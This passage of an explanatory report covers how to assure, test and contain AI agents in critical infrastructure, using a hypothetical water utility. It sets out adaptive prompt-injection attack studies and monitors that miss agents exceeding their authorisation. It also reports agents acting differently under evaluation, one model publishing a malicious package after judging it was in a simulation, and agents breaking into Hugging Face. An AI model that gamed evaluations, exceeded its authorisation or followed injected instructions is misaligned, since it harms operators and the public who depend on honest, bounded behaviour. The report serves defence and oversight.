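*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests remedies such as rotating reviewers between tasks, deliberately making approval take more effort, flagging approvals that seem careless, and assigning reviewers with the expertise to judge the agent's work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a feature of Amazon's agent platform that lets reviewers change the values in a request or add missing information, instead of only accepting or rejecting it. For the billing server, a useful request would specify the server, the patch, the expected interruption and how to reverse the installation. The utility could also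 test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a fake request that they should reject.

Reviewers also need time. Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found supervising agents demanding, even when their overall workload fell. A manager who gives an engineer 200 approval requests a day on top of their usual work is in effect choosing to have nearly all of them approved.

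Automatic checks avoid the problem of reviewer fatigue, but they also make mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that receives the user's messages and the agent's requests but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval. In an evaluation, the original version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. In the missed cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

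### When every step is permitted

Checks on individual actions, whether by a person or a program, can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions, as in the simulated chemical plant. Suppose the utility adds a backup billing server, and the agent asks separately to patch it and the main server. Each request is reasonable, and a different member of staff approves each one. If both servers restart at the same time, nobody can pay a bill. To prevent this, the check on the second request has to include whether the first server is still restarting.

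Lotfi and Karim give two examples that also involve no attacker. An agent that manages a 5G network could gradually reduce the capacity reserved for emergency services. Each change would pass its local check, but together they would make the network miss its required recovery time. A hospital agent could bring forward several discharges, each for a good reason, and still break a rule on how long the hospital must observe patients overall.

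Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google that checks the sequence of an agent's actions. Before the agent starts, a separate LLM turns the user's request into a policy, using only the request and the descriptions of the tools. An attacker who plants text in something the agent reads later therefore cannot alter the policy. If a user wants to refund the person who sent them money last week, the policy makes the agent list the transactions first. The agent can then send money only to someone on that list, and only the amount that person sent. A simple list of allowed tools would have to let the agent send any amount to anyone.

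Tiffany and colleagues analysed what an attacker with full control of the agent could still do under Sapien's policies. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks in one set of tests and 62% to 85% in another with longer tasks. On the longer tasks, they ruled out about twice as many attacks as lists of allowed tools did. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the policies. However, a vague request produces a broad policy, and Sapien will not stop the agent from deleting the wrong file if the user asks for it. They therefore recommend a separate confirmation step for operations that are irreversible or otherwise high-stakes.

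Rules can also come from the documents that accompany an agent's skills. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns these rules into conditions that a program checks against everything the agent has done so far. In one example, an agent processing video for a self-driving car estimates how the camera moved, then uses that estimate to mark moving objects without first running the required check on it. The final file has the correct format, so a check of the file alone would accept it.

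In 152 runs with known answers, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and about one in ten of its alarms was false. It also found 34 violations in 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA. But it checks only the agent's tool calls, so it would miss a violation inside a script the agent runs. For the utility, a few fixed rules may be enough. The agent may patch one billing server only while the other is working, and may install a patch on staff laptops only after that exact patch has run on the test laptops for a day.

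### Low-risk tasks only, or gradual write access

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The same guidance also requires a person's approval for high-impact actions and recommends special credentials for them, which seems unnecessary if agents never take such actions. One explanation is that a low-risk task can lead to a high-risk action, as when an agent tidying up old files is about to delete the only copy of a contract. The agencies say that agents approved for low-risk tasks should not be able to progress to riskier ones on their own. They also recommend increasing an agent's access and independence in stages, so the restriction to low-risk tasks may be only a starting point.

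The case for granting write access gradually is that withholding it also has drawbacks. If the utility's agent may only report missing patches, staff have to install them, and the laptops may stay vulnerable for weeks. Malik and colleagues argue that read-only access limits agents' value, while giving agents the same rights as their users exposes too much to a single failure. Their own system is closer to the agencies' advice than this argument suggests, because a reviewed playbook makes the changes and the agent only chooses when to start it. This is a useful intermediate stage because the agent cannot run untested commands, although it can still choose the wrong playbook.

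The disagreement is largely about whether success with low-risk actions justifies trust with riskier ones. If the agent patches 1,000 laptops without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. That may be acceptable for laptops that staff can restore, but not for a controller that doses chlorine. The controller also presents different problems, so even a perfect record with laptops would be weak evidence that the agent can operate it safely. The operator should therefore expand write access one type of action at a time, based on evidence from that action on a comparable target, and decide in advance which failures would end that access.

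For severe and irreversible actions, the agencies' caution is better supported. Wider access would have to be justified by human approval, which often fails in tests, and by checks on sequences of actions, which still miss some attacks. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) found that the experiments it reviewed paid less attention to long tasks and interactions between people and agents than to attacks through prompts, memory and tools. The utility can reasonably let its agent patch laptops automatically and patch the billing server with approval. It should not let the agent change the chlorine controller on the strength of human approval, even if an independent safety function limits the dose.

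## Testing an agent and making the case that it is safe to connect

Suppose the water utility wants an agent to set one tank's target level every hour, so that the pump runs when electricity is cheap. This is the tank from the earlier example. A PLC holds the water at the target level, an independent float switch guards against overflow, and a full tank holds ten hours' supply. Before connecting the agent, the utility has to work out what to test for, how many tests to run and what it would prove if the agent passed them all.

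### Finding the unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous commands before testing starts. Engineers use it in aviation and other high-risk fields, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend it for agents. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) explains that STPA covers accidents in which the parts of a system interact unsafely although none of them has failed. An agent can easily cause such an accident by sending a valid but unsafe command to equipment that is working properly.

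*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides the method into four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the system's control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios in which a loss could occur.

The loss in this example is that the town runs out of water. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. A power cut is one of those conditions, not the hazard, because the utility cannot prevent it. If power cuts in the area last up to five hours, the utility might define the hazard as a tank with less than six hours' supply, which leaves an hour to spare. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* likewise defines the hazard for a chemical reactor as catalyst in the reactor while no water flows through the condenser.

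The control structure shows who sends commands to what, and what information comes back. Here the operators supervise the agent, the agent sends a target to the PLC, and the PLC switches the pump. A sensor reports the water level to the PLC and the agent. Drawing the structure may already reveal a problem, such as an agent that receives electricity prices but no warning of planned power cuts.

The analysts then look for commands that would create the hazard. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas writes each one in a fixed form that states the controller, whether it provides the command, the command, the circumstances and the hazard. One unsafe command in this example is "the agent provides a target below 60% while the town depends on the tank". The analysts find others by going through the four ways a command can be unsafe.

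| How the command is unsafe | Example for the tank |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it when needed | The agent leaves the target at 60% before a planned eight-hour power cut |
| The agent gives it when it should not | The agent lowers the target to 30% |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent raises the target ten minutes before the power cut, too late to fill the tank |
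| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps a low target that staff needed only while they cleaned the tank |

In the last step, the analysts ask why each of these might happen. The agent might lower the target because electricity will be cheaper tomorrow, because it read last month's list of power cuts, or because someone hid an instruction in a weather report. A correct command could also fail to reach the PLC. The utility can then test each of these cases.

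Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the tank must always hold at least six hours' supply. The utility can enforce much of this by having the PLC reject any target below 60%. It also needs a second constraint, that if the level drops below 60% anyway, the PLC must start the pump and alert the operators. A minimum target doesn't help with the eight-hour power cut, so for planned cuts of more than five hours, the operators have to suspend the agent and fill the tank themselves.

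*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes enforcing constraints from STPA with information-flow control, which restricts where data from each source may go. This is difficult with an LLM because anything a tool returns can influence all of the model's later reasoning. To be sure that no outside message could affect the tank, the utility would need a program to reject every target from a session in which the agent had read such a message.

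The utility can use STPA to identify which commands its tests have to cover. STPA does not estimate how likely these scenarios are, and analysts can still overlook one.

### Five stages of testing

CISA and its partners advise operators to test first on infrastructure built for testing, then on realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners would also reverse the phased increase in access described earlier if the agent fails. The utility could combine this advice in five stages, using the invented thresholds in this table.

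| Stage | The agent's authority | Evidence needed to advance | Result that sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | None | 3,000 varied simulated days without a request that would break a constraint | Any such request, or a result that engineers cannot explain |
| The same model of PLC, pump and float in a workshop | Control of the test equipment | The PLC rejects every forbidden target, and the float stops the pump in 300 tests | One forbidden target accepted, or one failed stop |
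| Running beside the operators | Can read live data but has no credential to change anything | Three months, including a storm, without a dangerous proposal; every shift has practised taking over | A dangerous proposal, or much worse results than in simulation |
| Limited authority | One tank, with targets from 60% to 90%, while an operator is on shift | Six months without breaking a constraint | A broken constraint, an attempt to use another credential, or a failed takeover drill |
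| Wider authority | Nights and weekends, then other tanks | Separate evidence for each further tank | Any of the results above, or a change to the model, tools or equipment |

Simulation lets the utility test situations that would be dangerous or rare in the real plant. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend collecting several responses to each prompt to show the full range of an agent's behaviour. The utility should judge safety by the worst response, since a good average can hide a single dangerous target.

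Tests in the workshop can reveal faults that the simulation left out. For example, the agent may send 0.8 for 80% while the real PLC reads it as 0.8%. A virtual copy of the PLC can speed up the tests, but it would not show whether the float sticks. CISA and its partners consider such a copy suitable when engineers don't need to model physical effects.

Running beside the operators exposes the agent to real sensors, messages and weather, but its proposals don't affect what happens next. If it proposes a tank level of 65% and the operators keep the tank at 80%, its next readings still come from a tank at 80%. A series of proposals that would have slowly caused trouble may therefore look harmless. So the first weeks of limited authority are still a test, and the utility should staff them as one.

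The utility should set the thresholds before each stage begins, because a team under pressure to finish can explain away almost any single failure. After a failure, the agent should return to the earliest stage whose evidence the failure puts in doubt. If the live PLC accepts a target of 55%, the utility has to repeat the workshop tests, and if the supplier replaces the model, testing has to start again in simulation. The plant should fall back to conventional control while engineers investigate.

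### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of completing $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on an agent's failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such 3,000-trial tests would have no failures. But an agent that fails at this rate and takes 10,000 actions a day would fail about 10 times a day, and the tests can't rule this out.

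The definition of a trial therefore affects what a test can show. In the utility's simulation, one trial is a whole day of 24 decisions, so 3,000 days without harm could still mean a rate of one bad day in 1,000, or about one every three years. Counting days instead of single commands also catches harm that builds up over several permitted steps.

A single failure among the 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000. The utility would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to 1 in 1,000. If it modifies the agent to fix the fault, the earlier trials tested a different agent, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

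The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. An operator who relies only on failure-free operation needs about 3 million hours of it, or 342 years, to show that a system has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A vendor with 1,000 identical installations could collect those hours in about four months, but only if all the installations ran the same version under comparable conditions.

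Engineers who design safety functions work with targets of this size. IEC 61508, an international standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). It sets different targets for functions that work continuously, such as keeping a motor below a safe speed, and functions that have to act at most once a year, such as the float. The table adds the failure-free evidence that each target would require at 95% confidence.

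| Level | Continuous function: dangerous failures | Clean operation needed | Function on demand: failed demands | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 per 100,000 hours | 34 years | Fewer than 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 per million hours | 342 years | Fewer than 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 per 10 million hours | 3,420 years | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
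| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 per 100 million hours | 34,200 years | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Engineers cannot wait 342 years, so they mostly support such claims with failure data for individual components, redundancy and a controlled design process. The standard requires this evidence as well as the numbers, so a float switch does not meet any SIL merely by working 300 times. An LLM has no comparable record of component failures, and engineers cannot inspect its design for errors as they would a relay circuit. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. A vendor misuses the term if it advertises an agent as "SIL 2" because the agent has run for a long time without an accident.

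The utility can avoid the problem by demanding less of the agent. Suppose the agent and the PLC together would overfill the tank no more than once a year, and the float fails no more than once in 100 demands. The tank then overflows no more than once in 100 years, or about once in 876,000 hours. Showing this directly would take about 300 years of operation without an overflow. Showing each bound separately takes three years of operation without an overfill and 300 successful tests of the float, although the confidence that both bounds hold drops to about 90%.

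Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the float is independent of the agent and the PLC, as in the earlier example.

### Attackers who keep trying

An attack that works only 1% of the time can still be a serious risk if the attacker can repeat it. Over 300 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, and sending 300 emails takes almost no effort.

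Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures. The best recent evidence is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), which tested seven models in 100 simulated tasks. In one task, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the booking tool's reply contains injected text meant to make the agent record blood pressure readings in a health app. The attack counts as successful only if the agent calls the health app's recording tool with almost exactly the attacker's values.

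The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent had up to 20 attempts per task, so the group had up to 320. The agents could see how close each attempt had come, share notes and copy each other's best results. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each model completed without being successfully attacked by Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker.

| Model under attack | Tasks without a successful attack after 150 attempts | After up to 320 attempts |
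|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon did best by a wide margin, but its result depended heavily on which model attacked it. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked, Argon resisted in all 100 tasks for 150 attempts. A company that tested only with Flash might have concluded that the problem was solved.

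The results also suggest that the attacker learned from earlier attempts. Argon as a defender lost 13 tasks in the first 150 attempts. By the end it had lost 34, compared with about 26 expected if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34 tasks when the attacker worked from a fixed list of methods, but in only 5 when the attacker started without a list and could reuse methods that had worked on earlier tasks.

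The figures don't predict how often an agent will cause harm in use. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals so that a model could not pass by recognising an action as dangerous. Some models might refuse a harmful request more often. They also switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models. In a smaller test with those defences on, the attacker still succeeded in 6 of 80 tasks against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts. The study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

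An earlier competition covered those companies' models from 2025. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

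An agent can resist almost every attack attempt and still be vulnerable in many of its tasks. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas.

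Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. An outsider would rarely know this much about the utility's agent. However, the 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker could therefore develop an email against a model that anyone can use, then send the utility only the version that works.

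The utility should test its own agent, with its own tools and defences, against an attacker that adapts. It should report how many tasks the attacker broke, how many attempts the attacker made and which model the attacker used, since a resistance rate means little without these details. Even a perfect result would cover only the attacker tested, so the utility should still limit the agent's permissions to those it would accept if an attack succeeded.

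### Changes after the test and behaviour during it

A test covers one combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions. A supplier can change the model behind a service without changing the product's name. Tools can change too, as the postmark-mcp package did. The utility should therefore treat any difference from the versions it tested as a reason to test again.

The trials must also resemble the agent's real work and vary enough. Running the same ten days 300 times gives 3,000 trials but little information about an eleventh day. Alhazmi's simulated-plant experiments have the same weakness. Lotfi and Karim report that most agent benchmarks contain no concrete policy for the agent to follow, so a tester cannot use them to check whether a whole series of actions stayed within a company's rules.

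An agent may also behave differently because it has recognised a test, which can make it look safer or more dangerous than it will be in use. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation to get good results. By contrast, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package after deciding that it was in a simulation.

Testers can make this less likely by using realistic data, varying the time of the tests and removing obvious signs such as a server named "test". They can also compare the agent's decisions in simulation with what it proposes on live data while running beside the operators. If it kept the tank above 75% in simulation but often proposes 60% live, the utility should find out why before giving it any authority. A close match is reassuring, but the agent may still behave differently once its commands take effect.

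### CSIRO's five assurance criteria

The CSIRO survey by Thapa and colleagues explains why a good research result may be of little use to an infrastructure operator. Researchers can usually repeat an experiment offline and inspect the model, whereas an operator must keep its service running, gets few opportunities to test, and often buys a model whose workings the vendor keeps secret. The survey derives five assurance criteria from such constraints. Operators can already measure parts of each criterion, but usually not the most important part.

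| Criterion | What the operator needs | What it can measure today |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to containment | Staff bring an unsafe situation under control before it does serious damage | The time from a planted fault to a confirmed safe state, in drills |
| Explainability and interpretability | Staff can tell whether to trust, escalate or override a recommendation, or switch to a fallback | How many planted bad recommendations staff reject, with and without an explanation |
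| Adversarial robustness | The system stays acceptably safe when an attacker combines several methods | How many tasks a particular attacker breaks in a set number of attempts |
| Reducing supply-chain risk | Staff know the origin and version of each component and can quickly return to an earlier one | The share of components with a verified origin, and the time a rollback takes |
| Incident response | Staff can isolate the agent, preserve the evidence and keep the service running | Performance in a rehearsed incident |

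Time to containment is the easiest to measure because the utility can time it in a drill and compare the result with how long a tank takes to empty or overflow. Incident response is also measurable, but only for the incidents that staff rehearse. The supply-chain figures are precise, but Thapa and colleagues point out that, like a bill of materials, they do not prove that a component behaves safely.

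Explanations are harder to assess. A fluent explanation may persuade an operator to accept bad advice, so the utility should count how often operators make correct decisions instead of asking them whether they found the explanation helpful. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether tools that explain AI decisions are good enough for operational technology.

The evidence on adversarial robustness is the furthest from what operators need. Thapa and colleagues want proof that a system stays safe when, for example, an insider and a poisoned document threaten it at the same time. Baek and colleagues examined 22 attack studies and 11 benchmarks. They found that most of the evidence concerned single agents, few defences had been tested against an attacker who adapted to them, and different measures of success made results hard to compare. No current test would give the utility a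 single trustworthy score for adversarial robustness.

### An assurance case for one tank

Suppose the agent has completed the first three stages, and the utility has to decide whether to give it limited authority. For six months, while an operator is on shift, the agent would be allowed to set the target level of one tank between 60% and 90% once an hour. The assurance case begins with the narrow, checkable claim that this will not cause the tank to overflow, or the town to run out of water during a power cut of up to five hours.

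The argument is that the claim holds even if the agent always chooses the worst permitted target, because equipment the agent cannot change prevents both losses. The table breaks this argument into parts and lists the invented evidence and remaining doubts for each.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot set a target outside the range | The PLC rejected 59%, 91%, 900%, negative numbers and text; an attempt to change its limits with the agent's credential failed | The PLC may have an unknown flaw, or the agent may find another credential |
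| A tank at 60% supplies the town for six hours | Two years of consumption records | A burst main or a heat wave could empty it faster |
| The pump stops before the tank overflows | The float worked in 300 tests, and an engineer inspected its separate wiring | The float could jam between inspections |
| Staff can take over if the agent or PLC misbehaves | Every shift took over within 20 minutes in drills | Nobody has practised during a major storm |
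| The live system is the one the utility tested | A program compares software versions before each start | The supplier could change its hosted model without notice |

For the first part, the choice of tests matters more than their number. The PLC follows fixed rules, so testers learn more from trying values just inside and just outside each limit than from making 3,000 attempts at 20%.

The case does not rely on the agent resisting prompt injection. An attacker who took over the agent could switch the target between 60% and 90% every hour, which would waste electricity and wear out the pump, but the argument about overflow and supply would still hold. The utility may accept that cost or limit how often the target can change. It could not make such an argument for an agent that chooses the chlorine dose freely, because the claim would then depend on the agent's judgement, and the utility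 could not realistically run enough clean trials to support it.

Someone who did not build the system should try to refute the case. A reviewer might ask whether all 300 of the float's tests took place in summer, or whether the records include the new housing estate that opens in March. If the estate adds 25% to the town's consumption, a tank at 60% will last 4.8 hours instead of six, and the claim will be false even though the agent has not changed. The utility should therefore assign each doubt to a named person, decide what finding would suspend the agent's authority, and let that authority expire after six months unless someone renews the case.

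## Detecting trouble, stopping an agent and recovering

No assurance case removes every doubt, so before the water utility gives an agent even limited authority, its staff need to be able to notice trouble, stop the agent and repair the damage. They cannot arrange most of this during an incident, when they may not know which credentials the agent holds or who is allowed to switch it off.

### What must exist before an agent goes live

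If an agent has its own identity, staff can tell its actions from people's. Records of those actions are useful only if the agent cannot rewrite them, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend isolating agents in environments where they have no write access to logs. The utility can have the PLC and the purchasing system report what they receive to a separate log server, so that staff can compare those reports with the agent's own account. If the agent reports an order for two seals and the purchasing system recorded 200, the difference should trigger an alert.

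An alert should tell its recipient what may go wrong and how soon. "Tank 2 will be empty in 40 minutes" is more useful than "unusual agent activity". Checking that jobs finish normally can miss an attack. In March 2026, attackers added code to the vulnerability scanner Trivy that stole secrets and also ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. According to Aqua Security, the code sent the secrets to a web address that resembled the company's own. An alert for connections to unfamiliar addresses could have revealed the theft.

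On every shift, a named person needs the authority to stop the agent without asking anyone, and a way to do so that does not depend on the agent's own platform. Written criteria for when to stop it help, because a tired engineer can easily decide that an odd event is harmless. OpenAI's on-call staff let a test run continue after an alarm, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

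The utility also needs a rehearsed way to work without the agent. If nobody remembers how to order chlorine by telephone, the duty manager will hesitate to switch off the purchasing agent.

### The order of response

Staff should first halt new actions by blocking the agent's requests at the point where the application sends them to other systems. This works even if the model keeps producing requests. It also preserves the agent's memory and list of unfinished tasks, which staff would lose if they shut down the machine.

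Staff should then put any physical process in a safe state. Stopping an agent abruptly can cause harm if it is halfway through a task. For example, if an agent opens a drain valve to flush a tank for 15 minutes and staff stop it after ten, the valve stays open and the tank empties. An agent switching between two pumps might have stopped one and not yet started the other. The plant therefore needs a planned response to losing the agent, and an operator has to check for unfinished tasks. Keeping the last setting is not always safe, because that setting may be the mistake. If the process is already close to causing harm, the operator should deal with it before anyone blocks the agent. The independent safety function should never wait for either step.

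The next step is to revoke the agent's credentials, because anyone who has copied its token can still use that token after the agent is stopped. Staff should start with credentials that can read or create other credentials, then try each revoked credential to confirm that systems reject it.

Staff also have to find everything the agent started or delegated. A scheduled job keeps running under its own credential, a sub-agent may still be working, and a package stays on the registry until someone removes it. Staff can use the recorded delegations as a checklist.

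The utility should warn anyone who relies on the agent's output as soon as it suspects a problem, even if it does not yet know the cause. Finally, it should save the evidence and restore its systems from a backup that it can show was made before the incident. A large enough team can do several of these steps at once, but a small team should do them in order.

### How the Trivy breach continued in March 2026

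The February attack on Trivy gave an attacker a privileged token. The attacks that followed in March used ordinary stolen credentials. A company whose agent leaked a token would have to do the same cleanup as a company hit by those attacks.

Aqua Security says Trivy's team replaced its credentials when it disclosed the first breach on 1 March, but later found that the replacement was "not fully comprehensive". The project's GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), adds that the team did not revoke all the credentials at the same time. Replacing them took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new secrets.

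Suppose a team replaces nine passwords on Monday but waits until Wednesday to replace a tenth credential, which can read the store that holds all the passwords. An attacker who has the tenth credential can copy the nine new passwords on Tuesday. Revoking every credential before replacing any prevents this, but it stops all releases until the team has issued new ones.

On 19 March the attacker used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also changed the version tags of two GitHub actions, which are ready-made steps that run or install Trivy in other projects' workflows. A version tag is a label that the owner can move to different code, so workflows that fetched an action by one of the changed tags ran the attacker's code without being edited.

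One of Trivy's users was LiteLLM, software that lets programs call models from many companies and that agent frameworks and MCP servers often include. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the project believes the attack on its releases began with Trivy. Checkmarx, the security company that makes the KICS scanner, was also affected, according to its *Supply Chain Security Incident Update* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* on LiteLLM and Telnyx (2026) gives the registry's own timings.

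| Time (UTC) | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Trivy's team discloses the first breach and replaces credentials | Aqua Security |
| 19 March, 17:43 | The attacker starts moving the tags of the two GitHub actions | Aqua Security |
| 19 March, 18:22 | The malicious Trivy version becomes public | GitHub |
| 19 March, 20:38 | Trivy's team identifies and contains the attack | Aqua Security |
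| 20 March, 05:40 | The last altered tags stop delivering malicious code | GitHub |
| 22 March, 15:43 | The attacker publishes two more malicious versions on Docker Hub | GitHub |
| 22 March, 21:40 | The attacker makes internal Aqua repositories public | Aqua Security |
| 23 March | Checkmarx discovers an attack on its GitHub repositories | Checkmarx |
| 24 March, 10:39 | The first malicious LiteLLM version appears on PyPI | LiteLLM |
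| 24 March, about 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload | PyPI |
| 30 March | LiteLLM publishes a clean version from a new pipeline | LiteLLM |

The altered tags were still delivering malicious code nine hours after Aqua Security says it contained the attack. Three days later, the attacker published the new Docker Hub versions with separately stolen credentials. Even removing every malicious file would not have been enough, because on developers' own machines the malicious program installed a second one that kept running and checked a server for further code.

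CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports that an attacker obtained a key to the European Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. The Commission's first alerts came five days later, on 24 March. According to OODA Loop's *European Commission Confirms Data Breach Linked to Trivy Supply Chain Attack*, the attacker used the key to create new credentials and stole more than 300 GB of data. Revoking only the original key could therefore have left the attacker with access.

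Credentials also still worked at Checkmarx after its first response. According to a later timeline from Checkmarx (2026), attackers used credentials from the March attack to copy data from its repositories on 30 March. On 22 April, attackers used cached credentials to publish malicious versions of its tools again.

### Detection and recovery at LiteLLM

LiteLLM says its malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figures contradict this. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 19 minutes, and the quarantine followed 1 hour 12 minutes later. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads, while *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites a count of 46,996 in 46 minutes. The two counts differ mostly because they assume different time periods. PyPI's timings deserve more weight because it runs the registry and carried out the quarantine.

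FutureSearch, a user of the LiteLLM package, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the malware to PyPI. It also reports that someone using the owner's GitHub account closed the public warning as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the account. A project therefore needs a way to warn its users that does not depend on the accounts it uses to publish.

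*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three reasons why a compromised scanner, Trivy, could lead to malicious releases of LiteLLM: LiteLLM's pipeline ran every step in a shared environment, kept long-lived publishing credentials there, and installed Trivy without fixing its version. Trivy could therefore read secrets that only the release step needed. The attacker then appears to have bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. An alert for any version on PyPI that no release job had produced would have detected this within minutes.

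LiteLLM paused releases, replaced its credentials and gave publishing rights to new maintainer accounts. To find a known good state, it searched 20 earlier versions for signs of the malware and compared them with the source code. It also split its pipeline so that security scans and publishing run in separate environments.

Users could have limited their exposure. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that stops a machine from installing packages published in, for example, the last three days. This would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, although users need an exception for urgent security fixes. Pinning each component to an exact version of its code also helps, but only if that component does the same for whatever it loads. Some users who had pinned an old version of Trivy's main GitHub action could still receive malicious code, because that version fetched the second action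 by its movable tag.

### Which links are confirmed

Aqua Security confirms that credentials from the first breach remained valid and let the attacker keep some access. It is less clear how the attacker got the credentials for the 19 March attack, since the advisory says only that the attacker "could have" copied the new credentials.

PyPI states as fact that a token exposed through Trivy led to the malicious releases of LiteLLM and Telnyx, another Python package. LiteLLM is more cautious and hired Google's Mandiant team to help confirm the source. Checkmarx first called Trivy the "likely vector" but treated the link as established in a later timeline.

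CERT-EU also attributes the Commission's breach to the Trivy attack. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) explains that this is an inference. The Commission was using a compromised version of Trivy at the time, the attackers got in on the day that version appeared, and they misused the kind of cloud credentials that the malware collected. These facts make the link probable, but they do not show that the attackers got the stolen key through Trivy.

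The attacker's identity is also uncertain. The malware contains the name of TeamPCP, a known criminal group, and resembles the group's earlier tools. Aqua Security considers the attribution plausible but warns that the name could be a false flag.

### Measuring time to containment in an exercise

PyPI splits its response time into two parts, from upload to first report and from report to quarantine. An operator can time an exercise the same way, with more steps, to find the delays.

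Suppose the utility runs an exercise on a tank in its workshop. At 10:00, the exercise team uses a maintenance agent's credentials to open a drain valve, schedule a job to open it again at 11:00, and have the purchasing agent order 200 unneeded seals from a supplier that knows about the exercise. The staff on duty know that an exercise will take place that week, but not when. The times in this table are invented.

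| Time | Event | Minutes since the first harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The valve opens, and the purchasing agent places the order | 0 |
| 10:06 | A low-level alarm reaches the operator | 6 |
| 10:14 | The duty manager blocks new commands from the maintenance agent | 14 |
| 10:17 | The operator closes the valve and sees that the level has stopped falling | 17 |
| 10:26 | An administrator revokes the agent's token and confirms that the PLC rejects it | 26 |
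| 11:00 | The scheduled job opens the valve again with its own credential | 60 |
| 11:08 | The operator closes the valve | 68 |
| 11:15 | The administrator deletes the job, revokes its credential and finds the order | 75 |
| 11:40 | The supplier cancels the order | 100 |
| 11:50 | Staff finish checking that nothing else is active | 110 |

The effects stopped spreading after 100 minutes, and staff had confirmed this by 110 minutes. A team that measured only until the valve first closed would have reported 17 minutes.

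The longest delay came after staff revoked the token, because nobody looked for scheduled jobs or orders. If a prepared search had found both in ten minutes, staff would have deleted the job at 10:36, before it ran. If the supplier still needed 25 minutes to cancel the order, containment would have taken 61 minutes instead of 100. With a supplier's van leaving at 11:30, the order would have been cancelled before it shipped, and staff would not have had to return the delivery.

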